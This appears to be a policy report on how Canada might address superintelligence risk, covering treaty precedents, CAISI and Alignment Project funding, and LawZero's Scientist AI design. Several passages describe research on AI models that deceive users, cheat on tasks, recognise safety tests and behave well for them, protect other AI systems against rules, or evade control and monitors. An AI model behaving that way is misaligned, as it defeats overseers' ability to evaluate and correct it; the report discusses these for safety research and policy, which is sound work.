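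The 14-month timeline is misleading for the same reason. The Ottawa Process was fast because its organizers left out the great powers and most of the inspections, and an AI treaty needs both. A member that secretly kept a few thousand mines would break the law without endangering the world, but a single secret training run might endanger it. Withdrawals would also do more damage. The landmine treaty has survived the loss of five of its 166 members, but a ban on superintelligence would probably collapse if either superpower left. A government that suspected its rival of being close to a breakthrough would have a stronger reason to leave than Finland had.

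The Montreal Protocol is closer than the landmine treaty to what an AI treaty would need, because it bound the countries that made the product and used trade to bring in the rest. The draft that middle powers could start alone also uses trade, but its members would mostly be buyers trying to put pressure on sellers. In 1987 the biggest sellers were in the treaty, and most of the countries they had to win over were buyers. The plan depends heavily on the exceptions, which are chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and memory chips from South Korea.

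The ozone analogy fails worst on substitutes. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes doing all of the most advanced AI research in one international body, cites the switch from CFCs as a precedent and says that most current AI development could carry on. That would keep hospitals and banks supplied with AI, but it would not satisfy a government that wants superintelligence for military dominance, or investors who have paid for it. DuPont could support limits on CFCs and still expect to profit from selling substitutes, whereas it is much harder to see what OpenAI would sell in place of superintelligence.

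Detection is also harder for AI. In 2018 atmospheric scientists noticed that one banned CFC was declining more slowly than expected, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China without needing access to a factory. Training a model leaves no such atmospheric trace, and a large data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or running an old one. In a talk on MIRI's draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the speaker cites the Montreal Protocol only as proof that governments have done some of these things before, and warns the audience against treating the proposal as normal.

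Both older treaties also began with visible damage. Landmine campaigners could introduce ministers to people who had lost their legs, and the ozone talks followed the discovery of a hole over Antarctica. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) similarly contrasts the united response to the bombing of Hiroshima with today's disagreement about AI. Maslen and Herby asked whether governments must always wait for appalling casualties, and took hope from a then-recent agreement that banned blinding laser weapons in advance. That agreement is a precedent for acting early, though armies gave up very little by accepting it.

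Having time to correct a weak agreement may matter most. The first ozone limits were too weak, but governments could strengthen them as the science improved because the damage was slow and mostly reversible. If the people who fear a permanent loss of control over AI are right, governments could not fix weak limits after it happened.

Canada could still use the landmine treaty's method for a smaller agreement on reporting AI incidents, which would help its members even if the United States didn't join. Canada would set a fixed deadline, ask a friendly country to write the draft, and let only supporters vote. Campaigners could also try the tactics that worked on American landmine policy. They would have a stronger basis for pressing Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders have publicly accepted the danger and made promises about outside testing, than for pressing the White House.

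Ottawa would have to want the role, which put less strain on relations with Washington in 1997. President Clinton had been an early champion of a landmine ban, so Canada's initiative irritated Washington but did not threaten an industry it was determined to protect. Canada has been more cautious lately, even on weapons. Governments are now negotiating over autonomous weapons within the same UN convention that failed to ban landmines in 1996. Martin (2026), in *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, describes Canada's position there as one of "studied ambiguity" and urges it to publicly support a binding treaty.

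## Grants for safety research and the Canadian AI Safety Institute

Funding safety research is probably the least provocative thing Canada can do about superintelligence. It needs no treaty partner, gives Washington little to retaliate against, and draws on Canada's strongest asset in AI, its researchers. But a safety method protects Canadians from an American or Chinese model only if the model's developer uses it.

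### How a grant could change a frontier model

Seed funding is a small early grant that a government hopes will lead to something larger. It pays for the staff and compute a university team needs to spend a year or two testing an idea on a small model. If the idea works, it may attract a bigger funder, such as a foundation or a foreign institute, to pay for a test on a larger model. Developers then adopt the method because it helps them or because regulators require it.

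Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta has a federal grant to estimate how often a language model fails when the failures are too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a tester who runs 10,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million conversations without a failure. A statistical method that gave the same confidence with fewer tests would save developers money, so they might adopt it even if no rule required it.

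Adoption by developers is the weakest step for Canada. Developers have much less reason to adopt a safety method if it slows a model down or makes it refuse work that customers pay for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one project in five produces a method that works, half of those methods get money for a larger test, and developers adopt one in ten of those that reach that stage. Only one grant in a hundred would change a frontier model. Canada could double the number of successes by doubling the budget or by persuading developers to adopt two methods in ten.

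The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) has few ways to influence frontier AI developers. AI minister Evan Solomon said in 2026 that CAISI was looking at OpenAI's protocols, according to CTV News' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*. CAISI cannot make OpenAI change those protocols, however. Cohere has agreed to work with CAISI, but Cohere's models are well behind the frontier.

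### How CAISI works

Ottawa opened CAISI in November 2024 with an initial budget of $50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). A small office in the federal industry department oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners, while other organizations do most of the research.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity in Toronto, funds projects that academics propose. It gets $27 million of the budget, according to CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024). That leaves $23 million for the office and the National Research Council, a federal research agency that runs projects on the government's own priorities, such as cybersecurity.

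This arrangement let CAISI start work without first hiring a large staff. It is less useful for urgent work, because a professor with a one-year grant can't set other work aside to test a new model in the days before its release. CAISI's British counterpart, AISI, employs more than 100 technical staff who can do such testing.

### What CAISI has funded and published

CIFAR's first ten projects, announced in June 2025, each received $100,000 for one year, enough to support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Their topics included misinformation and making models follow human values. Two larger projects followed in November. One deals with AI-generated evidence in Canadian courts, and the other with AI that works less well for speakers of minority dialects.

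The National Research Council had started 13 projects of its own, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. The projects cover deepfake detection, robot safety, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and ways to test models.

CIFAR has been slow to spend its money. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reported that it awarded $2.4 million in 2025. It awarded about $2 million more in February and March 2026. After almost a year and a half of a five-year programme, it had announced grants worth about a sixth of its $27 million. This suggests that CAISI was not yet short of money for academics, although research programmes often start slowly.

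Davidson's list of first-year highlights includes a Vector Institute study of how accurate and reliable 11 leading models are. Researchers at Mila are developing safeguards for people who use companion chatbots, and another team is building a system to help civil-society groups detect disinformation campaigns.

CAISI itself has published less. With its foreign partners, it released test results and an inventory of risk-assessment tools in February 2025, then a research agenda on AI-generated content that July. It also contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to a joint multilingual evaluation of models. Its first blog post, on what evaluators should disclose about their tests, appeared in July 2026, according to the institute's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* web page. The advice is useful, but Canadians who want to know how dangerous the newest frontier model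 is have to look to Britain.

### The money promised in 2026

The $50 million for CAISI in the AI for All strategy is new money. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026) calls it "an additional $50 million". It is meant for tracking emerging risks, doing technical research and evaluating models openly. The strategy gives more than twice as much, $130 million, to turning AI research into businesses, according to McLauchlan's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (2026).

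On 3 December Solomon announced another $2 million for CAISI to study cyber defence, AI-enabled attacks and the security of AI agents. Days earlier, the government had disclosed an attack on an online export-control system that affected at least 4,600 people and organizations, according to Global News.

| Amount | Announced | Period | New money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million to create CAISI | April 2024 | Five years | Yes |
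| $1 million for the Alignment Project | July 2025 | Not stated | Apparently not, since it comes through CAISI's CIFAR programme |
| $50 million in AI for All | June 2026 | Not stated | Yes |
| $2 million for cybersecurity research | December 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |

The lack of a stated period matters most for the second $50 million. While the two budgets overlap, CAISI will have about $20 million a year if Ottawa spends that money over five years, or about $35 million a year if it spends it over two. The faster schedule would make more sense if AGI could arrive before 2030 and CAISI could hire quickly enough.

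### The Alignment Project

Canada's clearest contribution to research on superintelligence is the $1 million it gave to the Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the Government of Canada (2025), the project's backers had put up £15.9 million ($29 million) when it began in July 2025. The backers included Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropies. Yoshua Bengio sits on the project's advisory board.

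The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI and about 2 per cent of the total from Canada. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

At least five of the projects are Canadian. One belongs to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit. Four others are at universities, and each of those gets $165,000 for one year, perhaps with a second, as well as compute and expert help, as Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reported. Since CIFAR funds these four through its CAISI programme, Canada's contribution seems to be going to researchers at home. Besides Jiang's work on rare failures, they are:

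- Zhijing Jin, in Toronto, who is using game theory to look for provable limits on how groups of AI agents can misbehave.
- Linglong Kong, in Edmonton, who is asking whether more training can reliably correct a model that starts to deceive people or cheat on its tasks after release.
- Yonatan Kahn, in Toronto, who is generating artificial physics data whose true structure he knows, so that researchers can check whether a model has learned that structure.

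The first grants date from February 2026, so most of the projects have had little time to produce results. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* said a second round would open in summer 2026. *The Alignment Project*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. A Canadian team that succeeds with its seed funding may therefore have to look elsewhere for money for the next stage.

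The project's main attraction for Canada is its backers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have paid into the fund, so they have some reason to read the research it supports. This may give a Canadian method a better chance of being used on a frontier model than a grant from Ottawa alone would.

### How CAISI compares with the British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it gets £66 million a year. At the exchange rate Ottawa used for the Alignment Project, that is about $120 million, or 12 times CAISI's original annual budget. Britain spends about seven times as much per person as Canada. CAISI's original budget is closer to the American institute's.

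Britain is also moving further ahead. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million in October, again without saying over what period. That is more than twice the total Ottawa has promised CAISI since 2024. The same package included £60 million for AI-based cyber defence, compared with CAISI's $2 million for cybersecurity research.

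Canada can get some of the benefit of Britain's spending without matching it. On 13 October Solomon renewed CAISI's partnership with AISI in London. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), the institutes will exchange information on frontier models and evaluation methods, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. They can send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the two countries' intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

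A Canadian tester who spent a year at Britain's AISI would probably learn more about frontier models than one who stayed in Ottawa. But the partnership's value depends on Britain's own access to those models, and Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 a few weeks before the renewal.

### What $50 million buys

If a safety researcher costs $200,000 a year, including salary, benefits, office space and administration, $50 million would employ 50 researchers for five years. CIFAR's first grants provide much less per person, as little as $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher, and the university has to cover the remaining costs.

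The answer depends heavily on how much compute each researcher needs. The Alignment Project planned to offer up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Split evenly among 60 projects, that would be about $150,000 each. The table shows the results if every researcher needs that much each year, or far more.

| Compute per researcher per year | Cost of a researcher-year | Researcher-years for $50 million | Researchers employed for five years |
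|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | 250 | 50 |
| $150,000 | $350,000 | 143 | 29 |
| $800,000 | $1,000,000 | 50 | 10 |

Salaries also limit how many people CAISI can employ. If it offered salaries of $500,000 to attract people whom a frontier developer would also hire, and gave each of them $150,000 of compute, it could employ about 15.

The $50 million budget is too small for Canadians to train a frontier model to study. It would buy roughly 1,200 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 2025 prices, leaving nothing for staff or electricity, and training such a model may take at least 10,000. Most Canadian safety researchers will have to work on smaller models or on ones that companies let them use.

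Ottawa could support more safety research with the same money by giving researchers time on computers it is already paying for. Britain's AISI has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. Canada is planning a public supercomputer, and $95 million of its compute budget is for a secure facility led by the National Research Council and the federal IT agency. The Council already runs CAISI's government projects, so the facility would be a natural place to test models too sensitive for a university network.

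### Small grants or large ones

Small grants let a funder try many ideas when nobody knows which will work. The UK AI Security Institute did this in an earlier programme, giving 20 teams up to £200,000 each to work on protecting infrastructure and public services from AI failures, according to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*. A failed project costs little, and a small grant can bring in a statistician or an economist who has never worked on AI.

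A one-year grant may end just as the work gets interesting. A postdoctoral researcher needs a few months to get started and soon has to look for the next job. Turning a promising paper into software that a developer could use is slow and earns little academic credit, so it often doesn't get done.

A large grant can pay for engineers and compute for several years, but it risks much more money on one team being right. Ottawa has made one very large commitment, to LawZero, which is receiving $300 million from Canada and Germany together, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

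Canada's public funding has a gap between grants of about $100,000 and the far larger sum for LawZero. CAISI could use part of its new money to give its best early projects $1 million or $2 million each. It could reserve these grants for teams that have found a developer, regulator or testing institute willing to try their method. That would direct the money at adoption, the step most likely to fail.

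### Whether public money replaces private money

Developers already pay for safety research, so a government grant might only save them the expense. In 2023, the leading developers and several philanthropies set up an AI Safety Fund with more than US$10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a University of Toronto team studying how groups of AI agents punish rule-breakers. If Ottawa had paid for that project first, the companies could have kept their money.

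The Alignment Project, however, suggests that public funding can attract other funders. Public institutions helped start it, and new backers then added £12 million, almost half of it from OpenAI. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company would have spent that money on safety anyway. In commercial AI, Canada's three national institutes have attracted $37 million in private investment since 2021, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025). Safety research that doesn't lead to a product will probably attract less.

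Public money is hardest to replace when it funds research that companies have a reason not to pay for. Any developer has a reason to fund work on making models follow instructions, but it gains little from funding a test that might delay its launch. If the federal government concentrated on independent tests like these, it would displace very little private spending, and the results would be more credible because the developer had not paid for them.

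### When safety research makes AI more capable

Some safety research also helps companies build stronger models. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who wanted AI to do what people intend showed that they could train an AI system by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. Companies later used this method to turn language models into chatbots such as ChatGPT. It made the models better behaved, and the chatbots started a commercial boom.

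One of the Alignment Project's grants carries a similar risk. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. They hope to make the outcome of training easier to predict and steer. They will also test whether a related change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, anyone could use it to build a given model with less compute, which would slightly weaken a treaty that limited compute.

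This creates a dilemma for a country that relies on voluntary adoption, because the safety methods developers are most likely to adopt are those that also improve their products, and those methods are the most likely to speed up the race. A law would avoid this problem by requiring companies to use a safety method even if it made their models slower.

The risk that Canada's safety grants will help make models more capable is small, since a few million dollars adds almost nothing to what developers already spend on that. CAISI could reduce the risk further by asking each applicant how the work might help someone build a more capable model. It could also favour research on testing and monitoring, which usually reveals more about a model than about how to improve it.

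### Researchers who leave Canada

A grant may also train someone who then takes a job in San Francisco. CIFAR and the three national institutes warned the government in July 2025 of an "unprecedented global war for AI talent", according to BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid “global war” for talent*. Ottawa later paid $24 million to create 20 AI research chairs and renew 22 others, about $570,000 per chair. The chairs help keep senior professors in Canada but do less for a postdoctoral researcher whose one-year grant is about to end.

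Each departure is a loss for the Canadian economy, but it may not be one for safety. A researcher who joins Anthropic or Google DeepMind to work on alignment can use Canadian methods to change a frontier model, whereas work funded by a grant in Edmonton might never affect one. But the company might instead assign that researcher to make models more capable. CAISI could keep some of these people by offering longer contracts and better access to models, even if it could not match the salaries.

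### Topics that get little money

CIFAR initially chose to focus its programme on current and emerging risks and leave aside the possibility that superintelligence could threaten humanity's survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). That choice is still evident in the eight projects CIFAR announced in March 2026, which deal with AI's effects on society, including Indigenous control of data and the certification of AI for professional work. Apart from the four alignment projects and the National Research Council's work on AI agents, little of what CAISI has publicized concerns losing control of a very capable system.

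There is a good case for that focus, because deepfakes and fraud already hurt Canadians and Ottawa can act on the findings without OpenAI's consent. Anton Leicht, who wants middle-power governments to help their own countries cope with AI, would probably approve. But police forces, banks and social media companies also have reasons to pay for research on fraud, while far fewer organizations will pay to find out whether a model could evade its developer's control.

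A broader programme could include the kinds of research done at AISI. Its staff study whether models can do AI research on their own, copy themselves without permission or evade attempts to control them, and how people could keep control of a model that was partly misaligned. Canadian researchers could do much of this on models whose weights are public, without waiting for a developer to invite them.

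Verification suits Canada even better. None of the projects that CIFAR and the government have highlighted deals with how one country could check another's data centres, although Ottawa paid for similar research on arms control in the 1980s. Companies have little reason to develop tools that governments would use to restrict them. The work needs engineers and ordinary AI chips more than access to secret models, and it would do little to make AI more capable.

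## Public funding for LawZero's Scientist AI

Canada's largest single commitment to technical AI safety is the $150 million that Ottawa has promised LawZero, the Montreal non-profit Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025. This is three times the new money for CAISI. LawZero's researchers want to build an AI that estimates what is true and has no goals of its own. The success of the funding depends almost entirely on this one untested design.

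### What the two governments promised

On 16 September 2026, at the ALL IN conference in Montreal, Canada and Germany announced "up to" $300 million for LawZero. Canada's share is $150 million and Germany's is €100 million (just over $160 million), according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The shares total slightly more than $300 million, so at least one figure is probably rounded.

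The money will pay for more researchers and compute, according to LawZero (2026). LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing facility in Canada with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C. In February, when Ottawa signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer", LawZero was already planning to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*).

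The words "up to" allow both governments to pay less. LawZero's announcement doesn't include a payment schedule or any results LawZero must achieve to receive the money, though ministers may have agreed on such terms privately. The German payments may be hard to track because only three of the more than 80 lines in the digital ministry's budget clearly concern AI, according to *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*.

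The announcement also leaves open who will own the results. Canada is buying shares in Cohere but cannot do the same with LawZero, which is a non-profit. LawZero is governed by an independent board chaired by Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation. The announcement mentions no board seat for either government. BetaKit reported that LawZero chose this structure to protect its work from "market and government pressures".

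Germany has disclosed more about a much smaller deal. It plans to buy a symbolic one-euro stake in Cohere, which must in return protect jobs, research and investment in Germany, according to Presse Augsburg's *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere*. LawZero's only comparable public promise is the Berlin office.

### The alliance with Germany

The partnership behind the award began as industrial policy. In December 2025, Canada and Germany formed a digital alliance, and their ministers stressed the need for "commercial champions", according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025). They planned a joint declaration to encourage the commercialization and adoption of AI.

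Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, signed the two countries' joint declaration on AI in February 2026, on the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference (heise online's *Bridging the Atlantic*). They also launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance to make both countries less dependent on foreign technology. The declaration named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

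By June, when the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched AI for All, Ottawa was presenting the alliance as a way to attract foreign investment and open markets for Canadian firms. Finland is considering joining, according to the AI Governance Tracker. Safety research is a small part of the alliance, but LawZero benefited from it. An AI lab outside the United States and China appeals to a minister who cares about sovereignty, even if he doesn't worry about superintelligence.

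### A predictor without goals

Companies usually train a chatbot in two stages. They first teach a model to continue human writing, and then reward it for completing tasks or giving answers that people rate highly. Bengio worries that both stages can create goals that nobody chose. A model that imitates people may also imitate their drive to survive, and one that is rewarded for pleasing people may learn to flatter or deceive them, because telling them what they want to hear can score better than telling them the truth.

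Imitation might also explain some stranger behaviour. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of models that break safety rules to protect other AI systems, which doesn't help with the user's task.

Bengio proposed his alternative, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor. A user gives the Predictor a statement and some context, and it returns the probability that the statement is true.

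LawZero would label the training data so that the Predictor does not confuse claims with facts. For example, the Flat Earth Society wrote that the earth is constantly accelerating upward, and the label would record only that the society wrote this. The Predictor would then estimate whether the claim is true, treating its truth as one possible reason the society made it. Only direct measurements, computer outputs and proofs would count as facts from the start. LawZero wants the Predictor to learn how liars and flatterers behave without learning to imitate them.

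LawZero would also train each version of the Predictor on a fixed set of past data, and developers could not choose between versions based on what happened once people used them. A prediction can cause the outcome it describes. If a forecaster announces that a bank will probably fail, for example, customers may panic and cause the failure. A developer who kept the version with the best record after release might therefore end up selecting systems that make their own predictions come true.

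The Predictor could still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training would not reward it for causing one effect rather than another.

### Averaging over competing explanations

The Predictor's target is a Bayesian probability. It starts with a wide range of possible explanations, favouring simple ones, and gives more weight to those that fit the data. To answer a question, it averages over the explanations:

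P(harm) = sum of P(explanation) × P(harm if that explanation is true)

The example below uses made-up numbers. An AI model has passed a safety test, and a hospital wants to know how likely the model is to cause serious harm in use.

| Why the model passed | Weight | Chance of harm if true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is safe | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| The test was too easy | 30% | 20% | 6.0% |
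| It recognised the test and behaved well for it | 10% | 50% | 5.0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **11.6%** |

A system that relied only on the likeliest explanation would put the risk at 1 per cent, less than a tenth of the average.

Suppose researchers find signs that the model detected it was being tested, which are six times as likely under the third explanation as under either of the other two. The weights become 40, 20 and 40 per cent, and the risk rises to 24.4 per cent. Training a system to please the hospital would encourage it to play down the new evidence.

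In practice there are far too many explanations to list. Bengio and colleagues would train a second component, the Explainer, to propose a small set of relevant ones in plain language, so that people could see what an estimate depends on. But the Explainer might miss the one that matters, and a model might hold beliefs that it cannot put into words. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved the second problem.

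### The mathematical case for safety

Even with an honest training target, the process could by accident produce a Predictor that hides danger. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance of this:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Untrained, randomly generated Predictors can be grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

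They expect R to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Their example is a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of them. If each of those 10,000 errors had a 1 per cent chance and all were independent, the chance of them all happening would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

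Errors like these are unlikely to be independent. A Predictor that underestimated the harm of slow manipulation might approve most of the messages for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues call the calculation illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. They argue that such a shared mistake would also be rare, and that nothing in training would particularly favour it.

That argument is plausible, but nobody can yet quantify it. Bengio and colleagues write that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. To measure R for a capable Predictor, researchers would need untrained Predictors that scored just as well by luck, and there are almost none. Testers could disprove the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar scores, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

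The theorem also does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by poor data. A Predictor could satisfy it and still give terrible advice about a danger missing from its data.

### Evidence so far and plans for 2027

*Safety from Honesty*, published two months before the award, contains definitions, proofs and worked examples but no experiments, which it leaves to future work. Even the method for labelling the training data exists only as a list of requirements. A 2026 study that shares some authors with the paper found that language models can recognise noise added to their internal activity. That finding adds to the worry that models can detect when someone is testing them, but it does not show that Scientist AI would fix the problem.

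Bengio is more confident than this record suggests. According to HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume*, he told *Fortune* in January 2026 that he was now very confident people can build AI without hidden goals. His reasons may include unpublished work, which outsiders cannot check. The two governments seem to have backed a mathematical argument and Bengio's reputation more than a tested system.

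LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. It wants to use Scientist AI first as a check on other companies' models, and later to speed up scientific research. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia for training and evaluating core components. The performance of these components would be the first real evidence of whether the theory works in practice.

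As a useful experiment, LawZero could train a small Predictor and an ordinary language model on the same sources with the same compute. Researchers could then compare how often each one flatters users and how well its probabilities match events, and measure how much accuracy the new method loses. LawZero could do this long before it built anything close to a frontier model.

### Using a predictor to take action

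A system without goals becomes part of an agent as soon as someone uses it to choose actions. For example, a company could use the Predictor to find which of 1,000 business plans would probably earn the most, carry out that plan and repeat. The whole system would then pursue profit, even though the Predictor itself would not have that goal.

Bengio and colleagues would put any goals in ordinary computer code around the Predictor, where auditors could read them. This is an improvement over a goal hidden among billions of numbers in a model, but it moves the goals without removing them. In the bank example, a forecast of failure and a forecast of survival might each come true once customers heard it. Someone has to write the rule for choosing between them, and that rule expresses a preference about the outcome.

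The surrounding code would withhold an answer if, by the Predictor's estimate, giving it would raise the risk of harm too much. But if 100 answers each raised the odds of a disaster by 1 per cent and the effects compounded, together they would raise the odds by about 170 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to limit the total risk as well as the risk from each answer. They leave the safety of agents built around the Predictor to later research.

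Anyone with a copy of the Predictor could easily undo the design by training it further with rewards for success, and the safety argument would no longer apply. A good model of the world would be a valuable starting point for a dangerous agent, so who controls LawZero's results also matters for safety.

### Keeping pace with AI agents

When he launched LawZero, Bengio said that a system monitoring an AI agent must be "at least as smart" as the agent (TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). This requirement may be too strict for some tasks, since a building inspector can spot a missing fire exit without being able to design the building. It is probably right for a superintelligent agent that is trying to hide its actions.

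Agents have an advantage because they can learn from trial and error, while LawZero's rules forbid training the Predictor on the results of its own deployment. The Predictor could still use search tools, and developers could add records of past events to the data for its next version. But it couldn't learn lasting lessons until that version, while an agent might learn them immediately. Averaging over many explanations also takes more compute than giving a quick answer, which could be a serious drawback when an agent acts every few seconds.

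LawZero's 2026 design rules out starting the Predictor from an existing language model, because ordinary models learn from text without the labels that the safety argument depends on. Starting from one would be cheaper and could help LawZero catch up faster, and Bengio said in 2025 that LawZero would use open-source models in training. LawZero may still experiment with this approach, but the resulting model would not have the same guarantee.

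### Whether companies would adopt it

Frontier developers are unlikely to replace their agents with Scientist AI, since customers pay for systems that carry out tasks. They might add it as a check if it were cheap and caught faults that their own monitors missed. False alarms could deter them. If a company's agents took 10 million actions a day and the check wrongly stopped one in 1,000, someone would have to deal with 10,000 false alarms a day.

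A developer would also have to give the check access to its agents' activity. This is much easier for products already on sale than for a secret model that is helping to build its successor, which is where a loss of control might begin. *AI Safety* treats Scientist AI as one part of a wider system that also needs independent verification and operational controls, so companies that installed it would still need outside inspectors.

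Cohere would be a sensible first user. Both governments are taking stakes in the company, so they could ask it to try LawZero's work in a real product. If the trial succeeded, Cohere's competitors would have some evidence that using the method does not ruin a business. If Cohere refused, that would suggest companies in California are less likely to adopt it.

### The award beside frontier budgets

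The award is large for a safety lab. LawZero had raised just over US$35 million by August 2025 (Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*), and the public money is roughly six times that.

A budget of $300 million is small for a company that trains frontier models. Even if LawZero spent all of it on H100 chips, it could buy only about 7,000, fewer than it would need to train a frontier model. If LawZero hired 200 people at a total cost of $200,000 each per year, it would spend $40 million a year on staff and have $100 million left after five years, enough for about 2,300 chips.

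Bengio's plan in 2025 was to use the first round of money to demonstrate the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training a frontier model. The award is probably enough for a convincing demonstration, but it includes nothing for the much more expensive second step. A small Predictor that behaves well also may not persuade people who expect the worst problems to appear only in very capable systems.

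### One large award or many small ones

Canada's $150 million could have paid for more than 80 grants of $1.8 million, the largest the Government of Canada lists for the Alignment Project. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND (2026), took a broader approach to commercial AI, choosing ten finalists from five countries for a €125 million competition to build new AI labs.

Suppose that Canada had instead funded 83 small grants, each with a 2 per cent chance of changing how companies build frontier models, and that LawZero had a 10 per cent chance. The grants would produce 1.7 successes on average, so a success at LawZero would have to be worth about 17 times as much as a success from a grant to justify funding LawZero. These percentages are guesses, but they show how much the case for LawZero depends on the value of its success.

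Funding LawZero could bring large benefits. Most safety grants pay for ways to test or correct the kind of model that companies already build, whereas LawZero wants to build a different kind. Eighty university teams could not do that separately, because it requires preparing one enormous dataset, training one model on it and keeping the same engineers for years. The leading developers also use broadly similar training methods, so concentrating Canadian funding on LawZero would make the world's safety research more varied.

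The project's weakness is that it depends heavily on a few people and assumptions. If labelling claims and facts does not work outside science, LawZero may have to abandon much of the design. Staff whose jobs depend on the project will find it hard to admit that the approach has failed, and so will a minister who has called the $150 million proof of Canada's "very leading" role in AI safety (Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*).

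Ottawa could reduce this risk without cancelling the award. It could pay in stages and ask for the small comparison experiment before funding a large training run. It could also set aside 5 per cent of its share, or $7.5 million, for outside researchers to look for flaws, enough for 75 one-year grants of $100,000. LawZero would lose little by agreeing, since frontier developers will want independent evidence anyway.

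### Safety and technological sovereignty

The ministers who announced the award talked about sovereignty as much as safety. Solomon wants AI built "on Canadian terms", industry minister Mélanie Joly emphasised good jobs, and Wildberger said the project would strengthen technological sovereignty. Bengio also mentioned sovereignty in his statement.

The two aims fit together in some ways. With its own computing facility in Canada, LawZero would not have to rely on an American cloud company that the U.S. government could order to cut off its access. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, does not think today's AI poses catastrophic risks, according to HotNews.ro. Someone who agrees with him could still support the funding for the sake of Canadian science and industry.

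The aims conflict over who gets to use the results. Keeping a successful method for Canadian and German firms, or charging for it, would serve sovereignty and jobs, but Canadians would be safest if OpenAI, Google and Chinese developers all used it, which is a reason to give it away. Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary in Wildberger's ministry, admitted that no European law could stop an American superintelligence that took over the internet (rbb's *Bundesdigitalministerium*). A monitoring system used only in Europe and Canada probably wouldn't stop it either.

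Jarzombek also described LawZero's system as an AI with "values and morals" that watches over other AIs. In Bengio's design, the Predictor only estimates how likely a harm is, and people decide which harms count and how much risk to accept. If Canada and Germany want a say in those decisions, they need to negotiate for one while LawZero still needs their money. The same agreement could require LawZero to publish its safety methods for anyone to use, and to withhold copies of any powerful Predictor until testers know how easily someone could turn it into an agent.

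## Public consultation and opinion since 2025

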